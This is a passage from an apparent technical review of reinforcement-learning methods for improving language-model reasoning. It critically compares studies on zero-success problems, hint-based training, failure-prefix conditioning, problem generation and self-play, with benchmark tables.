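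ProRL's developers replied that, with longer training, their model found solution strategies beyond those of its starting model and solved a wider range of problems, even when many attempts were allowed. The gains were generally largest where the starting model had done poorly. If this is right, competition mathematics tests are unlikely to show the effect, because the starting models can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

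In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could either raise or lower the share of problems a model solved when given many attempts. After 200 steps of training on mathematics, the Qwen3 model usually did better with one attempt and worse with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task the model had rarely solved before, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming test. On AIME 2025, the results of a Qwen and a Gemma model changed in opposite directions after training on the same problems.

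The BoxNet result shows that reinforcement learning does not always narrow what a model can do. It is harder to say whether training added anything new, because a model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and training may have raised that rate.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies each model used in 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that the original model hadn't tried on the same question. On one programming question, the original model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster search method in 11 of its 16.

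Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the original model uses in 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in a set of 16. A second set of attempts by the same model would also contain some strategies missing from the first.

Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability that a model would choose each one. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These opposing effects help explain why accuracy with one attempt kept rising while the larger models' results with 16 attempts stayed almost flat. Some of the correct moves that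 rose into the top three started just below 5%, though, so the model could have found them in a few dozen attempts before training.

### A few decisions

If training mainly redirects abilities the model already has, changing a small number of its choices may be enough. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues had the original model write the solutions, compared its most likely next token with the trained model's at every step, and inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two differed.

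Replacing only about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%). Making the original model favour its most likely solutions more strongly brought no consistent gain on these problems, so the trained model's choices contained information that the original did not use on its own.

Some of those choices were trivial. The trained model began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the original model to start with that word raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. The later replacements added 5.2 points. When the team instead used the original model's most likely token at the same places, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit either.

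A few replaced tokens can still have a large effect because everything the model writes afterwards depends on them. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the original model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504. The original model could carry out the longer reasoning once the replaced tokens steered it there. This supports Yue and colleagues' view for this model and this kind of problem, although the trained model had learned where to steer the reasoning.

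The mixture also kept more of the original model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Higher accuracy therefore does not require the narrowing that usually comes with reinforcement learning. However, the method takes too much computing for everyday use because both models have to run at every step, and a comparison at equal computing would give the trained model more attempts.

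## Learning from problems the model never solves

When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so online reinforcement learning gets no signal from the hardest problems. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls a problem "zero-hit" if no attempt succeeds within the trainer's budget of attempts. Larger groups, such as BroRL's, make zero-hit problems less common but do not eliminate them. Many trainers also drop failed groups to save compute, which removes these problems from training.

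### How many problems give no signal

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 2,000 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. The model failed every attempt at 147 of them, about 7%, though the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may have cut off some solutions. Qu and colleagues report a far higher share of unsolved problems for the larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which solved fewer than half of the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems in 32 attempts each. The problem sets explain at least part of this difference, because Zhu and Han had filtered theirs to leave out, for example, problems with very long solutions.

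In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about small details in large images, such as the text on a distant sign. The models can zoom in on parts of the image. Over the first 50 training steps, all attempts were wrong in 38.0% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and in 44.1% for Google's Gemma 4 E4B.

The Qwen model soon stopped improving. Its accuracy on the hard test problems rose from 42.5% to 53.8% in the first 10 steps but was 50.0% after 200. The reported percentages imply that the test had 106 problems, so the small decline could be chance. The lack of any gain over the next 190 steps is better evidence of a plateau.

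### Waiting for a lucky success

As a model improves on other problems, it might start to solve the ones it used to fail. Zhu and Han tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on all 2,000 problems with GRPO for 1,200 steps and checking the 147 unsolved ones along the way. The share solved within 8 attempts rose to about 24% after 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off.

This is unsurprising given how few attempts the model made at each problem. Each step used 128 problems with 8 attempts each, which came to about 600 attempts per problem over the whole run. If the model's success rate on a problem stayed at 1 in 1,000, it had a 46% chance of solving it at least once. At 1 in 10,000, the chance was 6%.

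*QuestA* (2025) states this limit as a theorem. If every correct solution has a probability below δ and the trainer draws about 1/δ attempts in total, there is a constant probability that training never updates the model, however small δ is. For a single problem with a success rate of exactly δ, that probability is about 37%.

Progress can also come late and suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes abrupt improvements on hard programming problems after hundreds or thousands of training steps per problem. In a large mixed collection, each hard problem comes up too rarely for such jumps to happen often. More sampling is also inefficient if the attempts differ only in wording. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) reports that repeated attempts at a difficult problem often follow the same mistaken reasoning.

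*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists several remedies for problems the model never solves. A trainer can redistribute attempts among problems, derive a training signal from the failures, revise failed attempts using the known answer, or bring in outside guidance. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) proposes having the model practise on easier subproblems. Results from methods that use more outside help are weaker evidence about self-improvement.

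### Learning from failures alone

A model can fail at a problem for many training steps and then suddenly solve it. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such a change is near. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 steps on the same 1,024 problems, with 8 attempts per problem in each step. They then compared failed attempts at problems the model soon solved with failed attempts at problems that stayed unsolved.

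On the problems it soon solved, the model had been less certain of its choices near the start of its attempts. The team measures this with the ratio

early uncertainty = (average of e^H over the first 20% of tokens) / (average of e^H over all tokens)

where H is the entropy and e^H the effective number of options for the next token. If the model has 3 effective options on average at the start and 1.5 over the whole attempt, the ratio is 2. An attempt that settles on one approach at once has a lower ratio.

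A similar measure only weakly predicted which programming problems Qwen3-4B-Instruct would soon solve. In a random pair of one problem that was soon solved and one that stayed unsolved, it ranked the soon-solved problem higher about 61% of the time (95% interval 53% to 68%), compared with 50% for guessing.

Many of these sudden successes may not last. The team continued training twice from the same checkpoint and tested each version with 64 attempts per problem. On average, one version solved 120 problems that it had failed before and failed 116 that it had solved. The other gained about 118 problems and lost about 103. The team treats the version with 120 new successes as the better one, although its net gain was smaller. The model probably solves some of these problems in one set of 64 attempts and fails them in the next by chance.

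The team's training method, negative-augmented policy optimization (NAPO), uses early uncertainty to create a training signal when every attempt in a group fails. It rescales the group's ratios to run from 0 to 1 and uses the negative of each rescaled ratio as that attempt's advantage, so the attempt with the most early uncertainty gets −1 and the one with the least gets 0. NAPO uses ordinary GRPO for groups with at least one success.

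It may seem odd to penalize the most promising failures most. The reason is that an update changes a model's choice more easily where the model is undecided. The team's measure of this is

1 − Σp²

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. It is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens and only 0.02 if one has a probability of 99%. Penalizing an undecided attempt can therefore shift probability to another approach, while penalizing a confident one changes little.

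NAPO ranks failures on the same problem, but the evidence compares failures on different problems, so it doesn't show that the more uncertain of two failures on one problem is closer to a correct solution.

The table compares NAPO with GRPO, using the same number of training attempts:

| Test | GRPO, pass@1 | NAPO, pass@1 | Untrained, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 | NAPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
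| AIME 2024 | 28.3% | 29.9% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 73.5% | 71.4% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Math-Beyond | 13.4% | 13.5% | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

The gains in pass@256 amount to three more problems on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. With a single attempt, NAPO did slightly worse than GRPO on AIME 2025. On Math-Beyond, a test meant to show whether training takes a model beyond its starting abilities, the untrained model solved the most problems in 256 attempts. With Llama 3.1 8B, pass@256 rose from 33.3% to 37.8% on AIME 2024 but fell from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2025.

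The ranking seems to matter. When the team gave every attempt in a failed group the same small penalty, pass@256 on AIME 2024 was 17.5 points lower than with NAPO. The method adds almost nothing to training time. It needs only the answer check, so it counts as self-improvement as much as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

### Continuing after a failed attempt

Sarch and colleagues found that their image-searching models had given up or answered before finding enough evidence in 75% of failures for Qwen and 85% for Gemma. When the model gives a wrong answer in training, their method, Persistent Exploration, deletes the answer and the reasoning just before it but keeps the record of the areas already searched. It then adds a fixed sentence about looking elsewhere and makes the model zoom in again before answering.

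Between 18% and 29% of the attempts that first failed later succeeded. The share of groups with only wrong attempts fell from 38.0% to 23.0% for Qwen and from 44.1% to 25.5% for Gemma. Training also penalizes the deleted wrong answers. It teaches the model to judge whether to accept an answer or keep searching, because no answer key is available when the model is used.

The Qwen model reached 66.0% on the hard test problems, compared with 50.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Never Give Up, a method that makes additional attempts from scratch at unsolved problems, reached 59.4%. With 106 problems, the standard error of each score is almost 5 points. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore probably real, but the advantage over Never Give Up could be chance.

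Most of the benefit came from making better use of longer searches. Across all difficulty levels, the advantage over ordinary training was 7.6 points when the models could take 10 turns and 1.9 points with 2. Forcing the ordinarily trained model to use all its turns did not help overall.

Persistent Exploration uses no hints about the solution, but during training the trainer continues the search only when the answer key shows that an answer is wrong. The model therefore learns indirectly from the key throughout its attempts. The method suits visual search particularly well because ruling out one part of an image narrows down where the target can be, while a failed line of reasoning in mathematics may rule out much less.

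### Ordinary exploration methods on hard problems

Qu and colleagues tested whether common ways of encouraging exploration work when successes are extremely rare. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. In new samples, the model's average success rate on these problems was 0.57%, so it could solve some of them.

Rewarding entropy hardly changed the share of problems the model could solve in 8 attempts, and it made the model's choices increasingly random until training could not recover. Looser clipping, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, had much the same result, although the outcome depended strongly on the exact limit. Qu and colleagues explain that a rare success contains many tokens the model considers unlikely. One update makes some of these tokens more likely and the model's usual choices less likely, but it is too small to teach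 the whole solution, so the model becomes less certain without becoming more accurate.

Training directly for pass@k did not help either, and larger values of k gave worse results. If all attempts fail, this objective has no signal to work with. If one succeeds, the objective also rewards the failures in the same group, to encourage variety. With 8 attempts, one of them correct, and k = 4, the correct attempt earns 0.5 and each wrong one earns

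0.5 × (1 − C(6, 3) / C(7, 3)) = 0.21

This is 43% of the correct attempt's reward, so the contrast that should teach the model the rare solution becomes weaker.

### How easy problems can slow progress on hard ones

Adding easy problems to the training set can leave a model solving fewer hard ones, even though one might expect skills learned on the easy problems to transfer. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easy ones, which it solved about 30% of the time. The share of hard problems solved rose faster at first than with the hard problems alone, but levelled off lower. When the easy problems were ones the model solved about 60% of the time, even fewer hard ones became solvable.

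The team attributes this to ray interference, a known effect in reinforcement learning in which training favours problems where the model already earns rewards. In the simplest case, where one parameter controls a problem's success rate p, the expected gradient is p(1 − p). That is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and 0.001 at a rate of 1 in 1,000, so the easier problem's gradient is about 200 times as large. A language model uses the same parameters for all problems, so updates for the easy ones can make the behaviour needed for the hard ones less likely.

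To isolate the effect, the team trained a model on just one hard problem and one easy one. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model received no reward until one attempt happened to succeed, and then it learned the problem quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower. An equally easy problem with similar wording did less harm, though the team's account is inconsistent about whether it slightly sped up learning or slowed it down. Adding a version of the hard problem with part of the solution supplied clearly sped up learning. The experiment illustrates the effect, but two problems are too few to show how common it is.

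Some of the harm in the larger mixtures may come from dilution. If the runs had equal numbers of steps, a model given 256 hard and about 1,000 easy problems would train on each hard problem a fifth as often as a model given only the hard ones.

### Starting from part of a human solution

Qu and colleagues propose privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), which gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and tells it to continue. They test openings of several evenly spaced lengths and use the shortest one that leads the starting model to a correct answer. If none does, they use an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard-problem prompts include the opening. The model learns only from the text it generates, not by imitating the opening.

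Training with the opening supplied still helps after it is removed. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because a reasoning model often goes back over earlier steps, so its continuations pass through ideas that it could also reach unaided. Once the model has learned to finish from such a point, it only has to get near it on its own.

They tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. The model then solved more problems with the openings but fewer without them, and its unaided solutions no longer resembled the human ones. This supports the explanation, although the changed instruction may have altered the solutions in other ways.

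The table gives results with one attempt, and also with 16 attempts for the hard problems. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is generally harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
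| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Plain reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone raised accuracy from 0.6% to 13.6%, more than one would expect from the stalled-signal argument. POPE helped most in the mixtures, where it prevented most of the loss on hard problems. But the model trained on these hard problems, so the first two columns do not show how well it would do on new ones.

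On AIME 2025, most of the improvement came from the easy problems, and POPE added only 0.1 points to the largest mixture. On HMMT 2025, it added 3.4 points, or about one problem. With 16 attempts, the HMMT score rose from 60.1% to 70.4%, or about three problems.

Training the model to imitate the human solutions worked much worse than using them as starting points for exploration. Fine-tuning on the complete solutions gave 2.0% on the hard problems and lowered the AIME score to 33.9%. Fine-tuning on the same openings as POPE, followed by the model's own correct continuations, gave 5.1% on the hard problems and 38.1% on AIME. Imitation left the model's outputs with little variety, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

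POPE needs a human solution for every hard problem. It reinforces only reasoning that the model generates, so it is partly self-improvement, but a person has already worked out how to begin. Qu and colleagues expect POPE to fail where the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because the model could not build on the opening of the human solution.

### Restricting hints to what the model might write itself

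In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) also start from known solutions, but use them to produce training data for offline learning. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning until its results had gone 30 steps without clearly improving. They then collected 197 problems that it failed in all 64 attempts, and with 128 attempts it solved one of them.

Their method, Self-Steered Reasoner, works on one failed attempt at a time:

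- The model summarizes the attempt, compares it with the reference solution and writes a hint about the error. A second pass removes material that would give away the answer.
- The trainer compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the hint at every point in the attempt. It picks one of the ten points where they differ most and discards everything after it.
- The model continues from there with the hint, but may use only tokens that it would give a probability above 2% without the hint.
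- An answer check marks the result. If it is wrong, the new attempt goes through the same steps, for up to four rounds.

Suppose the probabilities of the next token being A, B or C are 70%, 29% and 1% without the hint, and 10%, 30% and 60% with it. The rule excludes C and rescales the hinted probabilities of A and B to 25% and 75%. The hint therefore makes B more likely than A, but cannot make the model write C.

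The trainer ran 16 attempts per problem through this process for up to four rounds, or at most 64 continuations per problem. It solved 60 of the 197 problems (30.5%) after one round and 147 (74.6%) after four. Correcting 64 different failures once each solved 102 problems, so repeated correction solved more with the same number of continuations. Choosing where to intervene also mattered. In a single round, the full method solved 60 problems, while intervening at random points solved 38 and starting again from the beginning solved 7.

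The 2% rule applies to each token separately, so a complete solution can still be extremely unlikely. If it needed 20 tokens with a probability of 3% each, the model would almost never write it unaided. This is how the method finds solutions that ordinary sampling misses, but "reachable" therefore describes only the individual steps.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on four solutions for each of the 147 problems, repeating some where they had fewer than four. They then resumed reinforcement learning with the original settings. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026:

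| Training after the plateau | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 52.2% |
| Solutions written with the answer in view, then reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 47.7% |
| Self-Steered Reasoner, then reinforcement learning | 66.8% | 57.4% |

Random variation between answers gives each difference a standard error of at most about 2.5 points, so the gains from Self-Steered Reasoner are probably real for these exams. All the scores are somewhat too high because each method's best checkpoint was chosen on the same tests. Qwen3-8B's pass@8 rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%, so the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. The smaller model's pass@8 rose more, from 66.0% to 72.6%.

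The initial reinforcement learning also lasted only about 100 steps, compared with thousands in ProRL. A longer run or larger groups might have got past this plateau without new data. Even so, an offline stage helped the model after online training had levelled off, once exploration had supplied solutions to new problems. This counts against the idea that offline learning helps only in the first rounds.

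### Why solutions written with the answer in view taught little

A model can easily produce correct solutions if it sees the reference solution. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this approach produced solutions to all 197 problems, 50 more than Self-Steered Reasoner solved. But training on these solutions didn't improve the larger model and made the smaller one worse.

A solution that the model writes after seeing the answer can look right without showing how to find that answer. The model may introduce a construction that makes sense only to someone who knows the result, or work backwards from the answer and present the steps as if they had led to it. Imitating these solutions then teaches the model to take steps that it has no reason to take on a new problem. Singh and colleagues dropped *STaR*'s answer hints for a related reason.

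The solutions also referred to the hidden material. Wu and colleagues found about 26 phrases such as "according to the hint" per solution when the model had seen the reference, compared with 0.015 for Self-Steered Reasoner. A model trained on such text learns to cite hints it was never given.

A direct test of the 2% rule compared the method with and without it, using the same failed attempts, hints and starting points. Without the rule, 68.6% of the continuations were correct, covering 92.9% of the problems, while with it 5.7% were correct, covering 32.0%. The rule therefore rejects most of the easy successes, but it also removes nearly all the phrases about hints. A looser limit recovers more solutions but lets through more of these phrases. The test did not include training a model on the unrestricted solutions, so it shows how the rule changes the data but not how much of the final gain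 comes from it.

Self-Steered Reasoner needs a complete reference solution for each problem, whereas POPE needs only the opening of one. It doesn't need a stronger model, because the model being trained writes the hints and its own solutions. Wu and colleagues describe this as self-improvement, though the model still relies on the reference solutions it is given.

### Hints from a stronger model

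Zhu and Han ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, on the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B could not solve. It solved 136, and they kept the 128 with the shortest text. The small model receives some of the larger model's steps as a hint and then writes its own complete solution. Its pass@8 on the 147 problems was 2.2% without hints, 34.0% with a quarter of the steps and 85.4% with all of them. Partial hints can therefore provide a training signal on many problems where all the small model's attempts had failed.

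The trainer withdraws the hints gradually. For each problem, it keeps a maximum number of solution steps to show, starting with the whole solution. Each time, it shows a random number of steps between zero and that maximum. If at least half of the model's 8 attempts succeed, that number becomes the new maximum. Failures never raise the maximum. As it falls from 9 steps to 1, the chance of getting no hint rises from a tenth to a half. By the end of training, about 60% of the prompts had no hint. With AdaBack, an earlier method that brings hints back after failures, that share levelled off at about 40%.

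| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average of nine tests | 22 unsolved test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.6% |
| Imitating the larger model's solutions to 128 problems | 39.8% | 13.6% |
| GRPO on 2,000 problems, no hints | 44.3% | 23.9% |
| AdaBack on 128 problems | 45.8% | 29.5% |
| Gradually withdrawn hints on 128 problems | 47.3% | 31.8% |

The untrained model had failed each of the 22 problems in 64 attempts, and none of the training used them. On 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, pass@256 was 57.8% before training, 60.0% after GRPO and 70.0% after training with withdrawn hints. For the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B, training with withdrawn hints also scored 10 points higher than GRPO on this measure.

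Zhu and Han conclude that 128 unsolved problems can be more useful for training than 2,000 mixed ones. However, they trained on the 128 problems only with hints, and Qu and colleagues' results suggest that concentrating on hard problems can itself help. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the hints from the effect of the choice of problems.

The comparison with imitation is also uneven, because fine-tuning took 15 minutes, while reinforcement learning took about 90 hours and let the model practise on many thousands of its own attempts. The comparison still shows that copying 128 solutions is a poor use of them, as in Qu and colleagues' experiments. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) instead combines the model's own reasoning with parts of expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

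Zhu and Han's method is the furthest of these from self-improvement, because a stronger model has to solve the problems first. The method could not help the strongest available model in the same way, and it leaves out any problem the stronger model cannot solve.

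## Finding new problems when the old ones stop teaching

Hints can make unsolved problems useful for training, but a model also stops learning from problems it always solves. GRPO needs groups of attempts that contain both right and wrong answers. With 8 attempts per group, only 34% of groups contain both at a success rate of 95%, and only 8% do at 99%. As the model improves, more of a fixed problem set becomes too easy, while others remain too hard for it to solve.

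*MagicBeanStalk* measured how few problems in a large collection can be useful. The study pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from open collections and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one 8 times. The model solved about 81% of the problems every time, failed 6.3% every time, and had a mix of right and wrong attempts on only 12.2%.

These shares depend on the training budget as well as the model. On a harder selection of about 15,500 problems, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens per attempt cut the share of unsolved problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. More attempts per problem also help. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, a group of 512 attempts has a 99% chance of containing at least one failure, which is one reason BroRL's large groups got more out of an old problem set.

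Adding problems of the wrong difficulty does not help much. The MagicBeanStalk team trained one model on 6,922 problems with the same mix of difficulty as the full collection, and another on the 862 of these that gave mixed results. After about one pass through the data, the model trained on the smaller set scored higher. STILL-2's developers had already faced a shortage of suitable problems in 2024, when they ran out of hard ones with known answers after a few rounds.

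### Starting from the model's own mistakes

A model that solves a problem 98% of the time has a 72% chance of making no mistakes in 16 attempts. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make the rare mistakes more useful by giving the model the opening of one of its own wrong attempts and training it to reach the right answer from there. POPE instead uses correct openings to make hard problems easier.

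They tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which made 128 attempts at each of 7,500 MATH training problems. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. For each of those 2,147 problems, they took one wrong attempt and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They measured how often the model reached the correct answer when continuing from each opening, and kept the opening whose success rate was closest to 50%. They then trained the model with a variant of GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem.

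| Training problems | Average of five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly mastered problems | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147, starting from wrong openings | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems, solved about half the time | 44.0% |
| The 2,898 MATH problems solved less reliably | 41.7% |

Each score averages 32 answers per question, so random variation between answers gives each difference a standard error of at most about 0.8 points. The 3.9-point gain is well beyond that, but the lead over training on new problems is not. Every run used the same update rule, so the rule could still improve the model when the training material was suitable.

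The last row is harder to explain, because many of those 2,898 problems should have given mixed results, yet training on them added only 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that many may have quickly become too easy. Another possible explanation is that wrong openings teach the model to recover from errors, which ordinary attempts do not. When the team supplied the first 30% of a wrong solution, accuracy fell by 6.5 points for the trained model and 12.0 for the starting model. The trained model also gained less from the first 30% of a correct solution (12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the starting model), so it had become more likely to abandon sound reasoning.

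This method levelled off too. Training beyond 600 steps on the same openings brought no further gain. When the team collected new mistakes from the improved model and continued training, the average peaked at 45.0%, half a point higher. That gain could be chance, especially since the comparison uses the checkpoints that scored best on the tests. Finding mistakes also takes more attempts as a model improves. Even 128 attempts per problem produced no mistakes on a third of the MATH problems.

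*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) turns the model's earlier answers into new tasks, in which the model has to improve a previous solution, sometimes by taking a very different approach. Training prioritises the starting points whose results vary most. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average accuracy on unseen mathematics problems after 16 revisions was 20.4%, compared with 18.7% for ordinary GRPO. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which differed by about half a point.

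Selecting only the most informative existing tasks gave 18.8%, almost the same as ordinary GRPO. In the two other areas where the team counted tasks, this selection made the model repeat a small number of tasks. A trainer can therefore choose problems of the right difficulty and still have too little variety.

### Building new problems from unsolved ones

A model that cannot solve a problem may still learn the skills that the solution requires. The MagicBeanStalk team tested this on 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all 8 attempts without running out of tokens. They collected solutions from a pool of five other models and derived a simpler subproblem from each solution. They then showed gpt-oss-120b the subproblem and its worked solution before asking the model to retry the original problem.

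The model then solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%. Chance explains only a small part of this. When the model retried about 1,250 problems that it had failed 8 times each, without any help, it solved 9.5% of them at least once.

The full method, published in October 2026, uses such subproblems to build new training problems:

- A stronger model splits a hard problem into two or three easier ones, and splits those again, down to three levels.
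- The team keeps a split only if the solved subproblems help at least one weaker model with the problem above them.
- The stronger model writes harder variants of the smallest subproblems and combines them, level by level, into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
- The new problem enters the training set if the model in training solves it in 1 to 7 of 8 attempts, with at least one correct solution that finishes within the token limit.

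The method produced at least one suitable problem from 74.7% of the hard problems. Simply asking a stronger model for variants succeeded with 43.8%.

With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics tests from 61.2% to 69.8%. Training on the full collection of existing problems raised it to 62.3%, and training on that collection after the team removed problems that were too easy or too hard raised it to 67.0%. The filtered existing problems therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain that the new problems did.

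Much of the improvement disappears when the models can write longer answers. The team evaluated the trained models again with higher token limits:

| Training problems | 16,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% |
| Suitable existing problems | 67.1% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Directly written variants | 66.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| MagicBeanStalk problems | 69.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

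Doubling the limit to 32,000 tokens raised the starting model's score by 14.6 points, more than any of the training did. The trained models had probably learned to finish sooner, and at the higher limit, training on the new problems added only 1.5 points. It helped more on 47 especially hard competition problems, where accuracy at the same limit rose from 16.2% to 27.1%, or about five more problems solved.

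Some of what the model learned also carried over to the problems it had failed. After training, it solved 25.0% of the roughly 1,250 original problems at least once in 8 attempts, compared with 9.5% before. But other models supply the solutions and write the problems, so the method is not pure self-improvement. Those models' answers are also not always reliable. When three models checked a sample of 150 mathematics problems, all three rejected the stated answer in 8% of cases.

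### Problems that get harder with the model

Software can produce an endless supply of some kinds of problem. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 programs, called environments, that generate problems of adjustable difficulty and check the answers. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers, and the lists get longer as the difficulty rises. Others cover integrals, sudoku and routes through networks.

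Training starts at the easiest level of each environment. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level in use, the trainer adds the next level. It also drops the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide.

The team compared adjusting the difficulty with using fixed ranges by training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication. With only the two lowest levels, the share of problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others eventually fell to zero and learning stopped, even though the program could still generate new problems. A very wide fixed range kept some problems useful, but most were too hard. Adjusting the difficulty kept the share of useful problems highest throughout training.

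The variety of environments also mattered. The team trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of training environments, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

One experiment tested whether new problems could end a plateau in the ProRLv2 model, which BroRL had also started from. The model had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Training it on the 400 environments raised its average on six tests by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing with the old problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

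This is strong evidence that the old problem set was limiting the model, but the two runs also used different training recipes. A second experiment used the same recipe for both problem sets, starting from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned only by imitation. Training on the environments gave an average score across six tests about 2 points higher than training on 103,000 mathematics problems. The tests include programming and logic, which favours the more varied training set. On AIME, the two results were similar.

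The main drawback is the human work required. People designed all 400 environments because leading models could not reliably write clear problems, varied generators and robust answer checks.

### Letting the model set its own tasks

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves programming tasks. Suppose it writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1. It may then have to work out the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or reconstruct the program from examples such as 1 → 3 and 2 → 5. Running the code reliably checks its answers. The model earns rewards for both correct solutions and the quality of its tasks (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

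Rewarding a model for the tasks it proposes can keep those tasks getting harder. *Dr. Zero* (2026) does this to train models that answer questions by searching for information. One copy of the model writes questions and another answers them. As the second copy improves, the first earns less reward for easy questions, which pushes it towards harder ones.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has the model write both the questions and the answers without any outside check, so the model can train on its own errors, as happens when a model marks its own attempts. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the question writer some human examples and selects medium-difficulty questions from both the human and generated sets.

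Some of these gains continue for several rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), an image-reasoning model with 8 billion parameters was trained without outside data, and its average accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% over three rounds. After two more rounds, the reported average was 56.6% and still rising. But training on fixed problem sets has often taken three to five rounds to level off, so five rounds are too few to show that self-made tasks prevent a plateau.

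### Conjecturing new theorems

Formal mathematics is a better test of self-generated problems because a proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. Researchers in this field often use expert iteration, which is essentially rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the proofs the checker accepts.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) shows how expert iteration runs short of new proofs to train on. Dong and Ma used LeanWorkbook, about 89,000 statements without proofs, translated for a second checker called Isabelle. After their model had proved 11.4% of the statements, it made 2.5 million attempts at the rest. Only 131 succeeded, about 1 in 19,000, so another round of training on those proofs had almost no effect.

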